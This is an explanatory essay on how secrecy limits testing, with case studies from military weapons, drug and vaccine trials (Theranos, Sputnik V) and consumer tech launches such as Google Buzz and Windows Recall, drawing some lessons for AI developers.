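Japan's navy kept its oxygen-powered torpedo so secret that most of a ship's crew did not know what was in the oxygen tank. It still fired the torpedo extensively at real target ships, and the torpedo was reliable. So a navy can keep a weapon secret and still test it properly, if it pays for the targets and tells some of the eventual users about the weapon.

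Germany had nearly the same failures as the United States, with torpedoes that ran deep, magnetic triggers that misfired and contact triggers that jammed. Enos, a former manager of a Navy torpedo project, blames the fact that in both countries the same organisation designed the torpedoes, tested them and accepted them for service. Secrecy made this arrangement worse in Newport by preventing the fleet from criticising the torpedoes, but an organisation can fail to question its own work even without secrecy.

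### The rehearsal that never took place

In April 1980 the United States tried to rescue the hostages held in its embassy in Tehran. Eight helicopters left an aircraft carrier at night for Desert One, a refuelling site in the Iranian desert nearly 600 nautical miles away. The plan required at least six to continue from there. One landed on the way after a warning of rotor blade failure, one turned back in a dust cloud after its instruments failed, and one reached the site with a hydraulic fault its crew could not repair. The commander called off the mission. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter struck a transport plane, and eight men died.

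The planners of the mission examined in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980) faced the same choice as a secretive developer. A full rehearsal would have tested their plan in realistic conditions, but it would also have revealed the plan to more people. The Joint Chiefs, who head the armed services, asked six senior officers under Admiral James Holloway to investigate. They concluded that many things that could have improved the odds "were not done because of OPSEC [operations security] considerations".

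The lack of outside review is the clearest example. Early on, the planners considered having a small group with special operations experience criticise the plan as it developed, but they decided against it to limit the number of people who knew. As a result, they reviewed their own work. The Joint Chiefs also did without the staff who would normally have examined such a plan for them. As far as Holloway's group could tell, nobody wrote a final version of the plan before the mission.

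The planners rehearsed the mission only in parts. Units trained at separate sites, and the planners tested the Desert One procedure with two transport planes and four helicopters. The real site was dark, very loud and more crowded than the rehearsal. Some helicopter pilots did not know who was in command there, or whether the people giving them orders had the authority to do so. Holloway's group thought a full rehearsal would probably have exposed such problems.

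Secrecy also kept information from the people who needed it. The mission's weather team had a table showing how often suspended dust occurred in each region and month. But the planners had kept the forecasters and pilots apart, using an intelligence officer to carry messages between them, and the dust surprised the pilots. The planners had also decided against sending a plane ahead to check the weather, because someone might have noticed it. The pilot who turned back was about 25 minutes from clear air. He later said he would probably have continued had he known this, and his helicopter would have been the sixth.

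Secrecy also partly determined the number of helicopters. Holloway's group estimated that planners without security constraints would have asked for at least 10, and perhaps 12. It found no operational or logistical reason, apart from secrecy, not to launch 11. If each helicopter independently had a 25 percent chance of dropping out, the chance of having at least six left would be about 68 percent with eight helicopters and 97 percent with 11. The real advantage would have been smaller, because a dust cloud affects every helicopter that enters it.

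By the standard used for the torpedo, secrecy is a documented cause of the missing outside review but only part of the reason for the missing rehearsal. The planners also thought they had practised the desert refuelling enough, and their plan kept changing as new intelligence arrived. Holloway's group judged that success depended totally on secrecy, noted that the mission had stayed secret, and said that no single change would have guaranteed success. It thought most of its suggestions could have been carried out safely with a more selective security plan, but called this its most controversial issue.

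Another explanation is that the six officers in Holloway's group, who were writing for the Joint Chiefs, may well have found it easier to criticise excessive secrecy than poor planning. William Odom, a member of the White House's National Security Council staff, read the full classified version of their report and concluded that it raised serious doubts about whether the Joint Chiefs could plan such operations at all. In *Comments on the Holloway Special Operations Review Group*, he wrote with a candour he thought the group "could not afford".

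### Simulating a war for the F-35

Some tests can't be run realistically in peacetime, even with plenty of money and no need for secrecy. The F-35, for example, is a stealth fighter built to survive against modern air defences. To test this in the open air, the Pentagon would need large numbers of the latest Russian and Chinese radars, missiles and aircraft, all working together, and it doesn't have them. Secrecy limits open-air testing further, because an F-35 that used its radar and jamming equipment as it would in a war could reveal those signals to anyone listening.

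The Pentagon therefore held its most demanding trials in the Joint Simulation Environment, a simulator at a naval air station in Maryland. Pilots sit in cockpits and fly simulated F-35s against simulated enemies. The official test consisted of 64 trials in scenarios that included defence against cruise missiles and combined attacks on enemy aircraft, according to ExecutiveBiz.

The simulator first had to pass verification, validation and accreditation. Engineers check that the software works as designed and compare its behaviour with data on the real aircraft and threats. An official tester then decides whether it is good enough for its purpose. Aviacionline's *F-35 moves towards full-rate production after Joint Simulation Environment accreditation* (2023) reported that the Air Force's operational test centre completed the accreditation for the F-35.

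The Pentagon had hoped to decide on full-rate production of the F-35 in December 2019, according to Navy Times' *DOD delays key F-35 tests, lowering chance of 2023 production decision* (2023). Technical problems with the simulator and the COVID-19 pandemic repeatedly delayed the trials. In its report for 2022, DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, warned that engineers might find more faults in the simulator. Engineers did find more, and the 64 trials took place in September 2023. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, more than four years late.

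This is probably the best case for replacing a field test with a simulation. The real conditions were unavailable, the simulator had to pass a formal check before its results counted, and full production was not decided on until those results were in. A less patient organisation would have used the simulator as it was in 2019, or made the decision without it.

Even so, the field data for validating the simulator were incomplete. Engineers can compare a simulated F-35 with a real one in flight, but they have no recordings of F-35s fighting a full-scale war against China. For that they depend on what intelligence agencies know about Chinese weapons, and an error in that intelligence would affect every trial in the same direction. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* also counts 65 deficiencies against the simulator's requirements that remained when the trials began. With only 64 trials,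 a failure that never appeared in any of them could still, by the 3/n rule, have a rate of nearly 5 percent.

The most serious limit of the tests was how late they finished. The manufacturer kept building F-35s during the trials, in what the Pentagon officially called low-rate production, and had produced more than 900 by the time the trials ended (Breaking Defense, 2023). Anything the pilots discovered in the simulator came too late to change how those aircraft were built, so any correction would require a refit.

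### An independent tester inside the Pentagon

After the torpedo failures, the Navy separated testing from design by creating an independent command for operational tests. Congress applied the idea to the whole Pentagon in 1983, when it created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, or DOT&E. The president appoints the director, who must be a civilian, and the Senate confirms the appointment. The director reports directly to the secretary of defense instead of to the officials who buy weapons.

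The office's legal powers address both of Newport's problems, secrecy and self-assessment. Section 139, which also defines operational testing, gives the director access to any Defense Department records the director considers necessary, with no general exception for secret programmes. The director can send observers to operational tests and must report to Congress every year. Before a major weapon goes beyond low-rate production, the office must tell Congress whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. For the F-35, DOT&E published this assessment in February 2024, a month before the production decision.

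A weapon can therefore stay secret and still have a partly independent critic, an arrangement that could also suit AI developers. The office is only partly independent because it belongs to the department whose weapons it assesses, and the secretary of defense controls much of its staffing.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used that control to order the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size, and to end its contractor support. He said the cut would remove duplication and save money, since the armed services have their own test organisations. Congress had put a separate office above those organisations because they belong to the services that want the weapons.

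Hegseth's order did not change the law, so the office kept its access to records and its duty to report to Congress. But with half the staff to read the records, attend the tests and check the simulators, it has to cover fewer programmes or examine each one less closely. Congress, journalists and outside engineers can make up for some of the lost scrutiny when a weapon is public, but very little of it when the weapon is secret.

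## Why do drug makers keep secrets and still run trials?

Drug companies guard their manufacturing methods and research plans closely, yet they usually test a new medicine on hundreds or thousands of patients, in hospitals they don't own, before selling it. In the United States and most other countries, a company cannot legally sell a new drug until a regulator approves it, and the regulator will not approve it without data from human trials. A company that refuses to run a trial for fear of exposure therefore cannot sell the drug. The regulator must also protect the company's trade secrets, so the company can show the regulator its data without showing its rivals. Some proposals to license or audit AI developers borrow from this arrangement.

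### From first application to approval

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States first sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an investigational new drug application, or IND. The application describes the drug's composition and manufacture, the results of animal tests and the plan for the first human study. The company then waits 30 days. If FDA reviewers think the study would expose volunteers to an unreasonable risk, they can impose a clinical hold, and the company may not begin until it has dealt with their objections.

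Human trials normally have three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to look for harm and find a suitable dose. In phase 2, they try it on a larger group of patients. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of patients at many hospitals. Phase 3 is the closest of the three to a real-world trial, but it is still somewhat artificial because doctors watch trial patients more closely than others and often exclude people with several illnesses.

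If the results look good, the company files a new drug application with full reports of its studies. Current federal regulations (eCFR) also require a summary about as detailed as a scientific journal would expect. After approving the drug, the FDA can use this summary to prepare a public explanation of its decision.

The FDA can also check the company's reports against the original records. Under federal regulations (*21 CFR 312*), its officers can inspect and copy the records of the doctors who run a trial (section 312.68) and those of the company (section 312.58). Hospitals that bought Epic's sepsis model had a confidential information sheet but no such right. The FDA can also keep a product off the market, while the Pentagon's test office can only report what it finds.

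In return, the FDA will not reveal even that an IND exists unless someone has already made this public, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an IND* (2014). At the next stage, under section 314.430 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), the FDA releases almost no data from a publicly known application before it sends the approval letter. One of the few exceptions allows the commissioner to release a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data, for example for an open meeting of outside advisers. An FDA employee who leaks a trade secret commits a federal crime and can go to prison for up to a year and lose their job. Manufacturing methods normally stay confidential even after approval.

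### What the public could not see

This arrangement makes companies test their drugs, but it leaves the regulator as almost the only outsider who can read the full results. For decades, doctors and patients depended largely on what companies chose to publish. A company could publish a favourable trial and leave an unfavourable one in the FDA's files. If it abandoned a drug as unsafe, another company might give volunteers a similar compound without knowing the earlier results.

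In 2001, the FDA proposed to publish data from trials of gene therapy and of animal tissue transplanted into people, including safety results and plans for future studies. BioCentury's *FDA proposes IND data disclosure* described this as a change to a policy of releasing "virtually no information about INDs", the applications companies file to test new drugs in people. The FDA argued that these treatments carried unusual risks that people needed to discuss openly, such as infections that could spread from a patient to the public. But it never put the rule into force and withdrew the proposal in November 2016, according to FDAnews' *FDA Withdraws Rule Proposing Public Disclosure of IND Data from Gene Therapies* (2016).

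Congress secured more disclosure by requiring it from the companies. A 2007 law requires sponsors of most drug trials after phase 1 to register them on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website, within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. The entry names the drug, the disease and the main outcome the trial will measure. The sponsor must usually post summary results within a year of collecting the last data on that outcome, but can get extra time while seeking a drug's first approval. So the FDA may still refuse to confirm that a company has filed an IND even when anyone can look up the trial online.

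Registration also makes it harder for a company to change a trial's main outcome after seeing the results. If it registers survival as the main outcome and then publishes a paper about tumour size, readers who compare the two can notice the switch. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* found that entries on ClinicalTrials.gov and the published papers still disagreed on essential points, and that most of the papers did not say whether the researchers would share data on individual patients.

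Europe went further with a policy that took effect in 2015. Under it, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, publishes the clinical reports that companies submit, after removing personal details and the passages it accepts as commercially confidential. The agency suspended most of this work in 2018 while it moved from London to Amsterdam, and resumed it in 2023.

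These reports can differ a lot from what was already public. *Reporting of harms in oncological clinical study reports* compared reports of cancer trials submitted to the EMA with registry entries and journal articles. The number of patients with at least one serious adverse event differed between the report and the registry in 15 of 32 trials, and between the report and the journal article in 5 of 13. For deaths attributed to adverse events, the report and the registry differed in 12 of 13. Some of these differences may have innocent explanations, such as different cutoff dates or definitions of events. But a doctor who has only the journal article can't tell that the numbers differ.

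The American registration law has one large exception, for medical devices that the FDA has not yet approved or cleared. The sponsor still has to send in the registration details, but ClinicalTrials.gov normally withholds them until the FDA approves or clears the device, and then publishes them within 30 days. If the FDA never does, the details may never appear. The rules now let sponsors ask for earlier publication, but don't require them to. The exception probably exists because rivals can copy many devices from a description, and because device patents are often easier to design around than a patent on a molecule. Because of the exception, an outsider often can't tell whether the maker of an unapproved device is running a trial, has abandoned one or never started.

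### The patent clock

Patents are one reason drug companies can test their products openly. A patent application normally becomes public 18 months after filing, so by the time of a large trial the molecule itself is rarely secret. A rival could analyse one of the trial's tablets, but the patent would stop it from selling a copy.

Patents also pressure companies to keep trials short. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies usually file when they discover a molecule, long before they can sell it, so each year of testing uses up a year of protected sales.

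In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) compare two prostate cancer trials published in the same year. One tested a treatment for cancer that had spread, in patients who mostly had a short time to live, and took three years. The other tested a treatment for early, localized cancer and took 18 years because the researchers had to wait longer to see who survived. A private company paid for the three-year trial, and the government's National Cancer Institute paid for the 18-year one.

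Suppose each treatment had been a new drug, patented the day its trial began and sold from the day the trial ended. The first would have had 17 years of protection left and the second only two. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 restores half a year of patent life for each year in trials, up to a total of five years, but does not extend protection beyond 14 years after approval. This would raise the second drug's protection to seven years and leave the first drug's at 17.

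To see whether such differences affect research, Budish and colleagues matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with the survival records of American patients. They divided the patients into 201 groups by type of cancer and how far it had spread. A cancer drug usually has to extend life to win approval, so the longer a group of patients survives, the longer the trial tends to be. Across all the groups, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7 percent fewer trials. Nearly 12,000 trials were for patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs, who had a five-year survival rate of about 10 percent. Just over 6,000 were for patients with localized cancer, whose survival rate was about 70 percent. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

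Evidence from leukaemias and lymphomas suggests that early cancers don't get fewer trials because they are harder to study or offer fewer promising ideas. The FDA has long accepted blood-cell counts and similar measures as evidence that a drug works against these blood cancers, so researchers don't have to wait for patients to die. If a shortage of ideas explained the pattern, it should have appeared in these cancers too, but Budish and colleagues found that longer survival did not go with fewer trials among them. Blood cancers also don't seem to attract more research in general, since those with short survival had about as many trials as other cancers with short survival.

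A second objection, that everyone prefers quick results, including governments and charities with no patent to worry about, is partly true. When the survival rate was 10 percentage points higher, there were 8.6 percent fewer publicly financed trials, and the number of privately financed trials was lower by about a further 4.4 percent. Of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor, essentially all were publicly funded. These comparisons are somewhat unreliable because the registry did not name a sponsor for about half of the trials.

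Budish and colleagues estimated that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long delays before a drug could reach the market. The figure is rough, and they could not determine how much of the problem comes from patents and how much from companies' general impatience for profit.

The study does not identify secrecy as one of the causes. Patenting an invention makes it public, and a company that relied on secrecy alone would not face a patent's 20-year limit. The study shows that companies choose diseases in which an adequate trial is short, not that they cut short the trials they run. The missing trials are therefore mostly of drugs that nobody developed.

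Budish and colleagues consider wider use of surrogate endpoints, the medical version of a proxy test, as one remedy. Blood pressure, for example, can stand in for heart disease. Surrogates can save years of testing, but a bad one can lead to the approval of drugs that don't help. Prostate cancer usually raises the level of a protein called PSA in the blood, but PSA does not drive the disease, so a drug that lowers it may not extend anyone's life. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate that is only reasonably likely to predict a benefit, on condition that the company then tests for the benefit directly. If the later trial fails, or the company never runs it, the FDA can withdraw the drug.

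### Theranos

Theranos, a California company founded by Elizabeth Holmes in 2003, promised to run accurate blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. In autumn 2013 it began selling tests to the public at Walgreens pharmacies. It had developed about 300 tests for small samples, but it only ever ran 12 of them on its own machine, the Edison. For the rest it used other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had modified. These facts come from a federal appeals court's *Order and Amended Opinion* (Ninth Circuit, 2025), which upheld the fraud convictions of Holmes and the company's president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani.

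Holmes and Balwani hid the machines Theranos had bought from other companies. They invited important guests to give blood in a room with an Edison or a newer prototype, and let them believe it was analysing their sample. The device was running a "null protocol", which did no analysis, and staff secretly tested some of the samples on the bought machines. At her trial, Holmes testified that Theranos had not disclosed its modified machines because they were a trade secret.

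A drug company could have kept the same kind of secret, but not from the FDA. Theranos could keep its secret from the FDA because it sold test results and kept the machines in its own laboratory. For decades, the FDA had chosen not to apply most of its device rules to tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself, partly because many of these tests came from hospitals that needed something no manufacturer sold. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) inspects the laboratories but does not require a clinical trial before a laboratory offers a new test. Theranos could therefore charge patients for Edison results before any regulator had decided whether the Edison worked.

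The Edison did not work well. Employees testified that it kept failing quality checks, and that Holmes and Balwani dismissed their warnings or blamed something else. One patient received a positive HIV result that two later tests contradicted. Patients were in effect the subjects of the Edison's first large trial, but nobody had told them, and nobody was collecting the results as researchers in a proper trial would.

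What outsiders could find out about Theranos depended on their legal powers. Pfizer asked the company technical questions in 2008 but couldn't make it answer them. It found the replies evasive and had no meaningful dealings with Theranos after that. Holmes later added the Pfizer logo to a favourable report and described the report to Walgreens as independent validation. CMS had the legal right to enter the laboratory. Its inspectors arrived unannounced in late 2015 and concluded that the laboratory's failings put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Theranos later voided every patient result from the Edison.

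Secrecy was at most part of the reason there was no trial. Holmes testified that trade secrecy was a reason for hiding the machines from business partners, but a company whose device keeps failing has a stronger reason to avoid an outside test. The company also needed no excuse for skipping a trial, because no rule required one. Secrecy probably did more to delay discovery of the failures, by keeping Walgreens, investors and patients from learning what the employees already knew.

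The gap in the rules remained after the company closed. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have gradually applied its device requirements to laboratories' own tests, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025.

### Sputnik V

On 11 August 2020, Russia became the first country to register a COVID-19 vaccine, Sputnik V. Its developer, the state-run Gamaleya Research Institute in Moscow, had tested the vaccine on 76 people and had not yet begun a large trial.

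Even the figure of 76 volunteers overstates the evidence. Logunov, Dolzhikova and colleagues (2020) reported in *The Lancet* that the institute ran two studies of 38 people each, one of a frozen vaccine and one of a freeze-dried version. Sputnik V consists of two different injections given three weeks apart, and 36 of the volunteers received only one. Only 20 people had received both doses of the frozen version, which was the one registered on 11 August. Neither study had a placebo group.

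All 40 people who received both doses produced antibodies, but antibodies were only a proxy for protection. No volunteer had a serious adverse event, though by the 3/n rule the true rate could still have been as high as about 4 percent. Nobody over 60 had taken part. The registration certificate nevertheless allowed the vaccine for a small number of people in vulnerable groups, including the elderly, according to Science's *Russia's Approval of a COVID-19 Vaccine Is Less Than Meets the Press* (2020). The certificate ruled out wide use until 1 January 2021.

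Russia ran the large trial afterwards, and registration was conditional on it. According to the trial's interim analysis in *The Lancet* (2021), researchers randomly assigned 21,977 adults in Moscow to the vaccine or a placebo between September and November 2020. From the day of the second dose, 16 of 14,964 vaccinated people caught COVID-19, compared with 62 of 4,902 in the placebo group. The researchers put the vaccine's efficacy at 91.6 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 85.6 to 95.2. The result was excellent, but nobody could have known it when the ministry registered the vaccine in August 2020.

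The dispute over the data had already begun in September 2020, when a group of scientists pointed out that some antibody values in the first paper seemed to repeat from one group of volunteers to another. Logunov and colleagues had promised to share individual participants' data on request, but Cordell (2020) reported that the institute had ignored at least two official proposals for access. Vlassov (2021), in *Sputnik V and Russia's covid-19 vaccine race*, wrote that many scientists had asked for the raw data and that, as far as he knew, none had received a reply.

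Bucci, Berkhof and colleagues (2021) raised further objections to the large trial in *Data discrepancies and substandard reporting of interim data of Sputnik V phase 3 trial*. They complained that the full trial plan was not public. The investigators had said they would share data only after the trial ended, and only with the approval of several parties, including a "security department". The public registry showed that on 17 September, ten days after enrolment began, the investigators had changed the main outcome from infections after the first dose to infections after the second. The 91.6 percent figure depends on this change, and the investigators had not published a reason for it.

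Bucci and colleagues also found the results suspiciously even, with reported efficacy between 90.0 and 92.7 percent in all five age groups. They calculated that results this uniform would occur by chance only about 0.4 percent of the time, even if the vaccine worked equally well at every age. This evidence is weaker than it first looks, because they also ran 18 similar tests and found no other major abnormality. If the 19 tests were independent, at least one result that extreme would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. A later team led by Kyle Sheldrick of the University of New South Wales put the chance of such uniform results at less than 1 in 1,000, according to Chemistry World.

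The Gamaleya Institute disputed the criticisms and said its research fully complied with international standards, according to The Moscow Times' *In Letter to The Lancet, Scientists Question 'Very Peculiar' Sputnik V Results* (2021). Individual participants' records could probably settle most of these questions. Without them, other countries had to decide how far to trust the published figure. More than 70 relied on it to approve the vaccine, according to Health Policy Watch. The Czech regulator said it did not have enough data to decide, while Slovakia had concerns but approved the vaccine anyway, Clinical Trials Arena's *Russian's Sputnik V Controversy On Raw Data* reported.

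The EMA began reviewing Sputnik V in March 2021. By July it had received incomplete clinical data and "hardly any" manufacturing data, according to an unnamed source quoted in The Moscow Times' *EU Approval of Russia's Sputnik V Vaccine Faces More Delays* (2021). The Moscow Times reported that the EMA and the World Health Organization were both still waiting for more data in September.

The institute could have given the EMA its manufacturing data in confidence, as other vaccine makers did, so secrecy is a poor explanation for these gaps. People who had dealt with the institute blamed its inexperience with foreign regulators, according to The Business Standard's *European efforts to assess Russia's Sputnik V vaccine stymied by data gaps*. The source in that article said several of the shortcomings were "major", meaning they would take a lot of work to fix, but none was "critical".

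The early registration came from the Russian government's wish to be first, not from secrecy. The day before, Svetlana Zavidova, who headed an association of Russian clinical research organisations, had asked the Ministry of Health to wait for proper trials, saying that a faster registration would not make Russia "a leader in this race". Secrecy did stop outsiders from checking the results after the trial. The "security department" is fairly direct evidence of that, although it does not explain why earlier requests went unanswered.

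Russia's regulator could demand the full data in confidence, but it was not independent of the developer. The Ministry of Health had paid for the first two studies and also issued the registration certificate. Alexey Chumakov, a researcher in Moscow, told Science that the ministry did not seek the views of Russian scientists the way the FDA does. For vaccines, the FDA routinely consults an independent committee of mostly academics.

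## What happens when software and devices are kept secret until launch?

A company can usually sell a phone or an app without first proving to a regulator that it works well. The company therefore decides how many outsiders try the product before launch, and it has a commercial reason to keep that number small. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Live Blog* (2010), Apple CEO Steve Jobs told reporters in July 2010 that when a company reveals its next product, people tend to stop buying the current one. A company that loses those sales, he said, has to stop developing new products.

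Software makers can also worry less about faults, because they can send customers a fix over the internet. Apple plans its releases around this. According to a Bloomberg report in the NZ Herald, a committee at Apple ranks the known faults in each new version of the iPhone's software. The worst can halt production of a phone. For less serious ones, engineers often start writing an update before the new version is out, partly because Apple has to finish that version several weeks early so factories can install it. By contrast, a drug maker can't take back a pill a patient has swallowed, and the US Navy needed 21 months to fix its torpedoes.

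### Google Buzz

On 9 February 2010 Google added a social network called Buzz to Gmail. Buzz gave new users a list of people to follow, drawn from those they emailed and chatted with. Within a day, users discovered that their public profiles could show these contacts to anyone. Google received thousands of complaints, according to the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, and the exposed contacts included ex-spouses, patients, students and employers. The agency also alleged that Google had enrolled some people in parts of Buzz after they clicked "Nah, go to my inbox".

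Google tested Buzz on more than 20,000 employees before launch. But it skipped its Trusted Testers, the friends and relatives of employees who often try products early, according to *Google Buzz Privacy Backlash Not Anticipated, Google Says* (Boulton, 2010). Tens of millions of people used Buzz in its first week, but neither that figure nor the number of complaints shows how many people had contacts exposed.

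In PRIVACY Forum's *The Google Buzz Launch* (2010), privacy campaigner Lauren Weinstein suggested that so many employees had missed the problem because they shared information with each other very freely and may have forgotten that other people keep parts of their lives separate. This was speculation, but it fits what went wrong. Publishing a list of the people a user emails could harm a therapist who emails patients far more than an engineer who mostly emails other engineers.

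JURIST's *Google's new "Buzz" service launched a variety of privacy concerns* (2010) called Buzz a "stealth launch", but also blamed haste. The evidence that secrecy narrowed the testing is thin. Todd Jackson, the product manager, told the Los Angeles Times' *Why Google Buzz isn’t labeled ‘beta’* (2010) that Buzz didn't start as an optional experiment inside Gmail because a social network is less useful until many people are on it. Google also showed Buzz to some outsiders in a laboratory where it tries out products in secret, according to an unnamed source in CNET's *What Google needs to learn from Buzz backlash* (2010).

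GigaLaw's *Feedback May Prompt More Google Buzz Changes* (2010) reported that Jackson conceded that testing on employees had not been sufficient. None of these accounts explains why Google left out the Trusted Testers. Secrecy and hurry are both plausible reasons, or Google may have thought that 20,000 people were enough.

### The iPhone 4

Apple began selling the iPhone 4 in June 2010 and sold more than 3 million in three weeks. A steel band around the phone's edge served as its antenna, and covering one part of the band with a hand could weaken the signal enough to drop a call. Steve Jobs said that 0.55 percent of users had called about the antenna or reception. That comes to about 16,500 people, and others probably had the problem without calling. The American carrier AT&T found that the iPhone 4 dropped more calls than the previous model, but the difference was less than one call in 100.

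Apple tested its phones extensively in-house. It had 17 chambers shielded from outside radio signals, where engineers tested phones in human hands and next to artificial body parts, according to MacRumors' *A Look Inside Apple's Wireless Testing Facilities* (2010). They also used a van to measure reception outdoors.

The trials by people carrying the phone around may have been much less realistic. Mokey's *Jobs Fixated on iPhone 4 Design, Ignored Antenna Concerns, Source Says* summarized a Wall Street Journal article whose anonymous sources said that Apple had disguised its field prototypes and, to prevent discovery, had given AT&T only a few phones and little time to test them. According to Gizmodo's *Did Concealment of Prototype iPhone 4 Devices Mask Reception Issues?*, the disguises made the prototypes look like older iPhones and would have kept the testers' hands off the antenna. Apple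 later gave customers free cases that kept their hands off the antenna in the same way.

A fairly small trial with undisguised phones could have caught the difference in dropped calls. Suppose the old model dropped 2 percent of calls and the new one 3 percent (Apple did not release the real rates). Testers would then need about 3,800 calls on each model for an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Forty people making five calls a day on each model would take 19 days. The same trial with disguised phones might have found no difference.

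But it isn't certain that every test phone was disguised. Ross Rubin, an industry analyst, said in Xconomy's *Was ‘Antennagate’ a Side Effect of Apple’s Secrecy Culture?* (2010) that there was no evidence the disguises had hidden the fault, since one disguised prototype doesn't show that Apple never tested a bare one. Jobs also said Apple had known that a hand would weaken the signal, as it does on other smartphones. If so, the disguises could have hidden how often the fault would bother people in daily life, but not that it existed. Secrecy is therefore a partial explanation. The anonymous sources gave it as the reason for the limited trials, but better trials might not have changed a design that Apple already knew had a weak spot.

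Secrecy also made the fault worse for customers, as Jobs more or less acknowledged. Apple hadn't shown the design to case makers because they had a history of putting such designs on the web. Few cases were available at launch, and Jobs estimated that only about 20 percent of buyers left the shop with one. So Apple's testers may have carried the phone in a case, while most customers did not.

### iOS 8.0.1

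On 24 September 2014 Apple released iOS 8.0.1 to fix faults in the week-old iOS 8, the iPhone's operating system. On the new iPhone 6 and 6 Plus, the update cut off many users' cellular service and disabled the fingerprint reader. Apple withdrew it within hours and released a working update the next day. Apple said the fault had affected fewer than 40,000 phones.

More than 100 people at Apple tested new software, and outside developers tried early versions. But Bloomberg's unnamed sources said testers often received the latest iPhones only when customers did. Tim Cook, Jobs's successor, had restricted the use of unreleased phones, and only senior managers could have one without special permission. Testers without a new model have to try the software on older ones as a proxy.

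This restriction probably mattered less here than it seems to. The iPhone 6 had been on sale for five days when Apple released the update, so Apple no longer had to hide the phone from its own testers. The testers may have had little practice with it, but they were also short of time. Bloomberg's sources described managers pressing to meet deadlines and teams approving software that later turned out to clash with other features.

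Greg Joswiak, an Apple vice president, later blamed how Apple had distributed the update, not the software. If he was right, testers with plenty of new phones could still have missed the fault unless they had installed the update exactly as customers would. The sources describe a general practice of secrecy that limited testing, but don't show that it caused this failure.

### Windows Recall

Of these four cases, Microsoft's Recall feature is the most directly linked to secrecy. Recall takes a picture of a computer's screen every few seconds so the owner can later search for anything they have seen. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 and planned to release it on 18 June, on a new line of computers called Copilot+ PCs.

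Outsiders found a serious flaw in Recall before its release. Recall read the text in its screenshots and saved it in a database on the computer. Willison (2024) highlighted an outside researcher's warning that malware could now steal a huge amount of valuable information from that single file. Recall would also have been on by default.

Microsoft has a large group of volunteers, the Windows Insiders, who try unfinished features and report problems, but it did not give them Recall. Windows Central's *A PR disaster* (2024) reported that Microsoft withheld the feature "to maintain secrecy" and wanted a big reveal on 20 May. Even Microsoft employees had to apply to a restricted programme to test Recall, and found it hard to get in. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2024) also wrote that Recall was "a tightly guarded secret" during development.

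Windows Central then gave a different "true reason": Microsoft wanted Recall to be exclusive to the new computers. Recall worked quite well on existing PCs, and a public test on them would have made this obvious. That motive is partly commercial, but it also depends on hiding something from customers. Microsoft also may not have needed volunteers to find all the flaws. A report in The Verge, quoted by Siegler, said that the company had already identified some of the security problems and was working on changes. So there is good evidence that secrecy was part of the reason Recall had no public test, but the record isn't clear enough to show that it was the whole reason.

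No customer lost data, because Microsoft changed its plans in time. On 7 June it said that Recall would be off unless the owner turned it on, and that it would decrypt the pictures only after the owner proved their identity. Six days later it cancelled the general release and decided to give Recall to the Insiders first, according to Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024). That test began in November, according to Microsoft's *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024). The month between the announcement and the planned release in effect served as a public review. If Microsoft had released Recall on the day it announced it, as Google did with Buzz, thieves might have discovered the flaw first.

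### When a patch comes too late

Weinstein defended Google's approach even though Buzz had gone wrong. Weinstein argued that a company that always avoids risk will innovate slowly or not at all, and that Google had admitted its mistakes and begun to correct them within a week. This argument is reasonable when a fault does no further harm once fixed. If a calendar app shows the wrong time zone, for example, fixing the error in one day instead of two roughly halves the trouble.

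When a product leaks private information, the harm continues after the fix. Google soon changed Buzz to suggest people to follow instead of following them automatically, but an ex-husband who had already seen a name still knew it. In 2011 Google settled with the FTC and agreed to independent privacy audits every two years for 20 years, which could help future users but not the people whose contacts Buzz had already revealed.

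A quick fix is also little help to someone who needs the product urgently. Apple replaced iOS 8.0.1 in about a day, but a phone that had lost cellular service couldn't call an ambulance in the meantime. Hardware is harder to fix. Apple sent iPhone 4 owners an update that corrected how the phone displayed its signal strength, but they still needed a case to keep their hands off the antenna.

A developer that relies on patches also has to test them, usually in a hurry. The iOS 8.0.1 patch did more damage than some of the faults it was meant to fix.

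### Reaching real users quietly

Developers have several ways to try a product on people outside the design team without a full launch. Each hides something different.

| Method | What it can keep secret | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Employee use | Almost everything, if no one leaks | Problems that affect people unlike the staff |
| Invited testers | The details, if testers keep to a non-disclosure agreement | Problems of people who would never volunteer |
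| Supervised labs | The design and files, which stay in the building | Faults that appear at home or after weeks of use |
| Release to a small percentage of users | Very little, since any user can post a screenshot | Rare faults, and faults that need many connected users |
| AI models under code names | The developer's identity and its launch plans | Faults in long tasks, and harm that users don't notice |

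Employee use is good for finding technical faults, because staff use the product every day and can describe problems precisely. It is much worse at predicting how strangers will feel about the product. Weinstein thought early adopters from outside the company could be misleading in the same way, unless there were enough of them and they led different enough lives.

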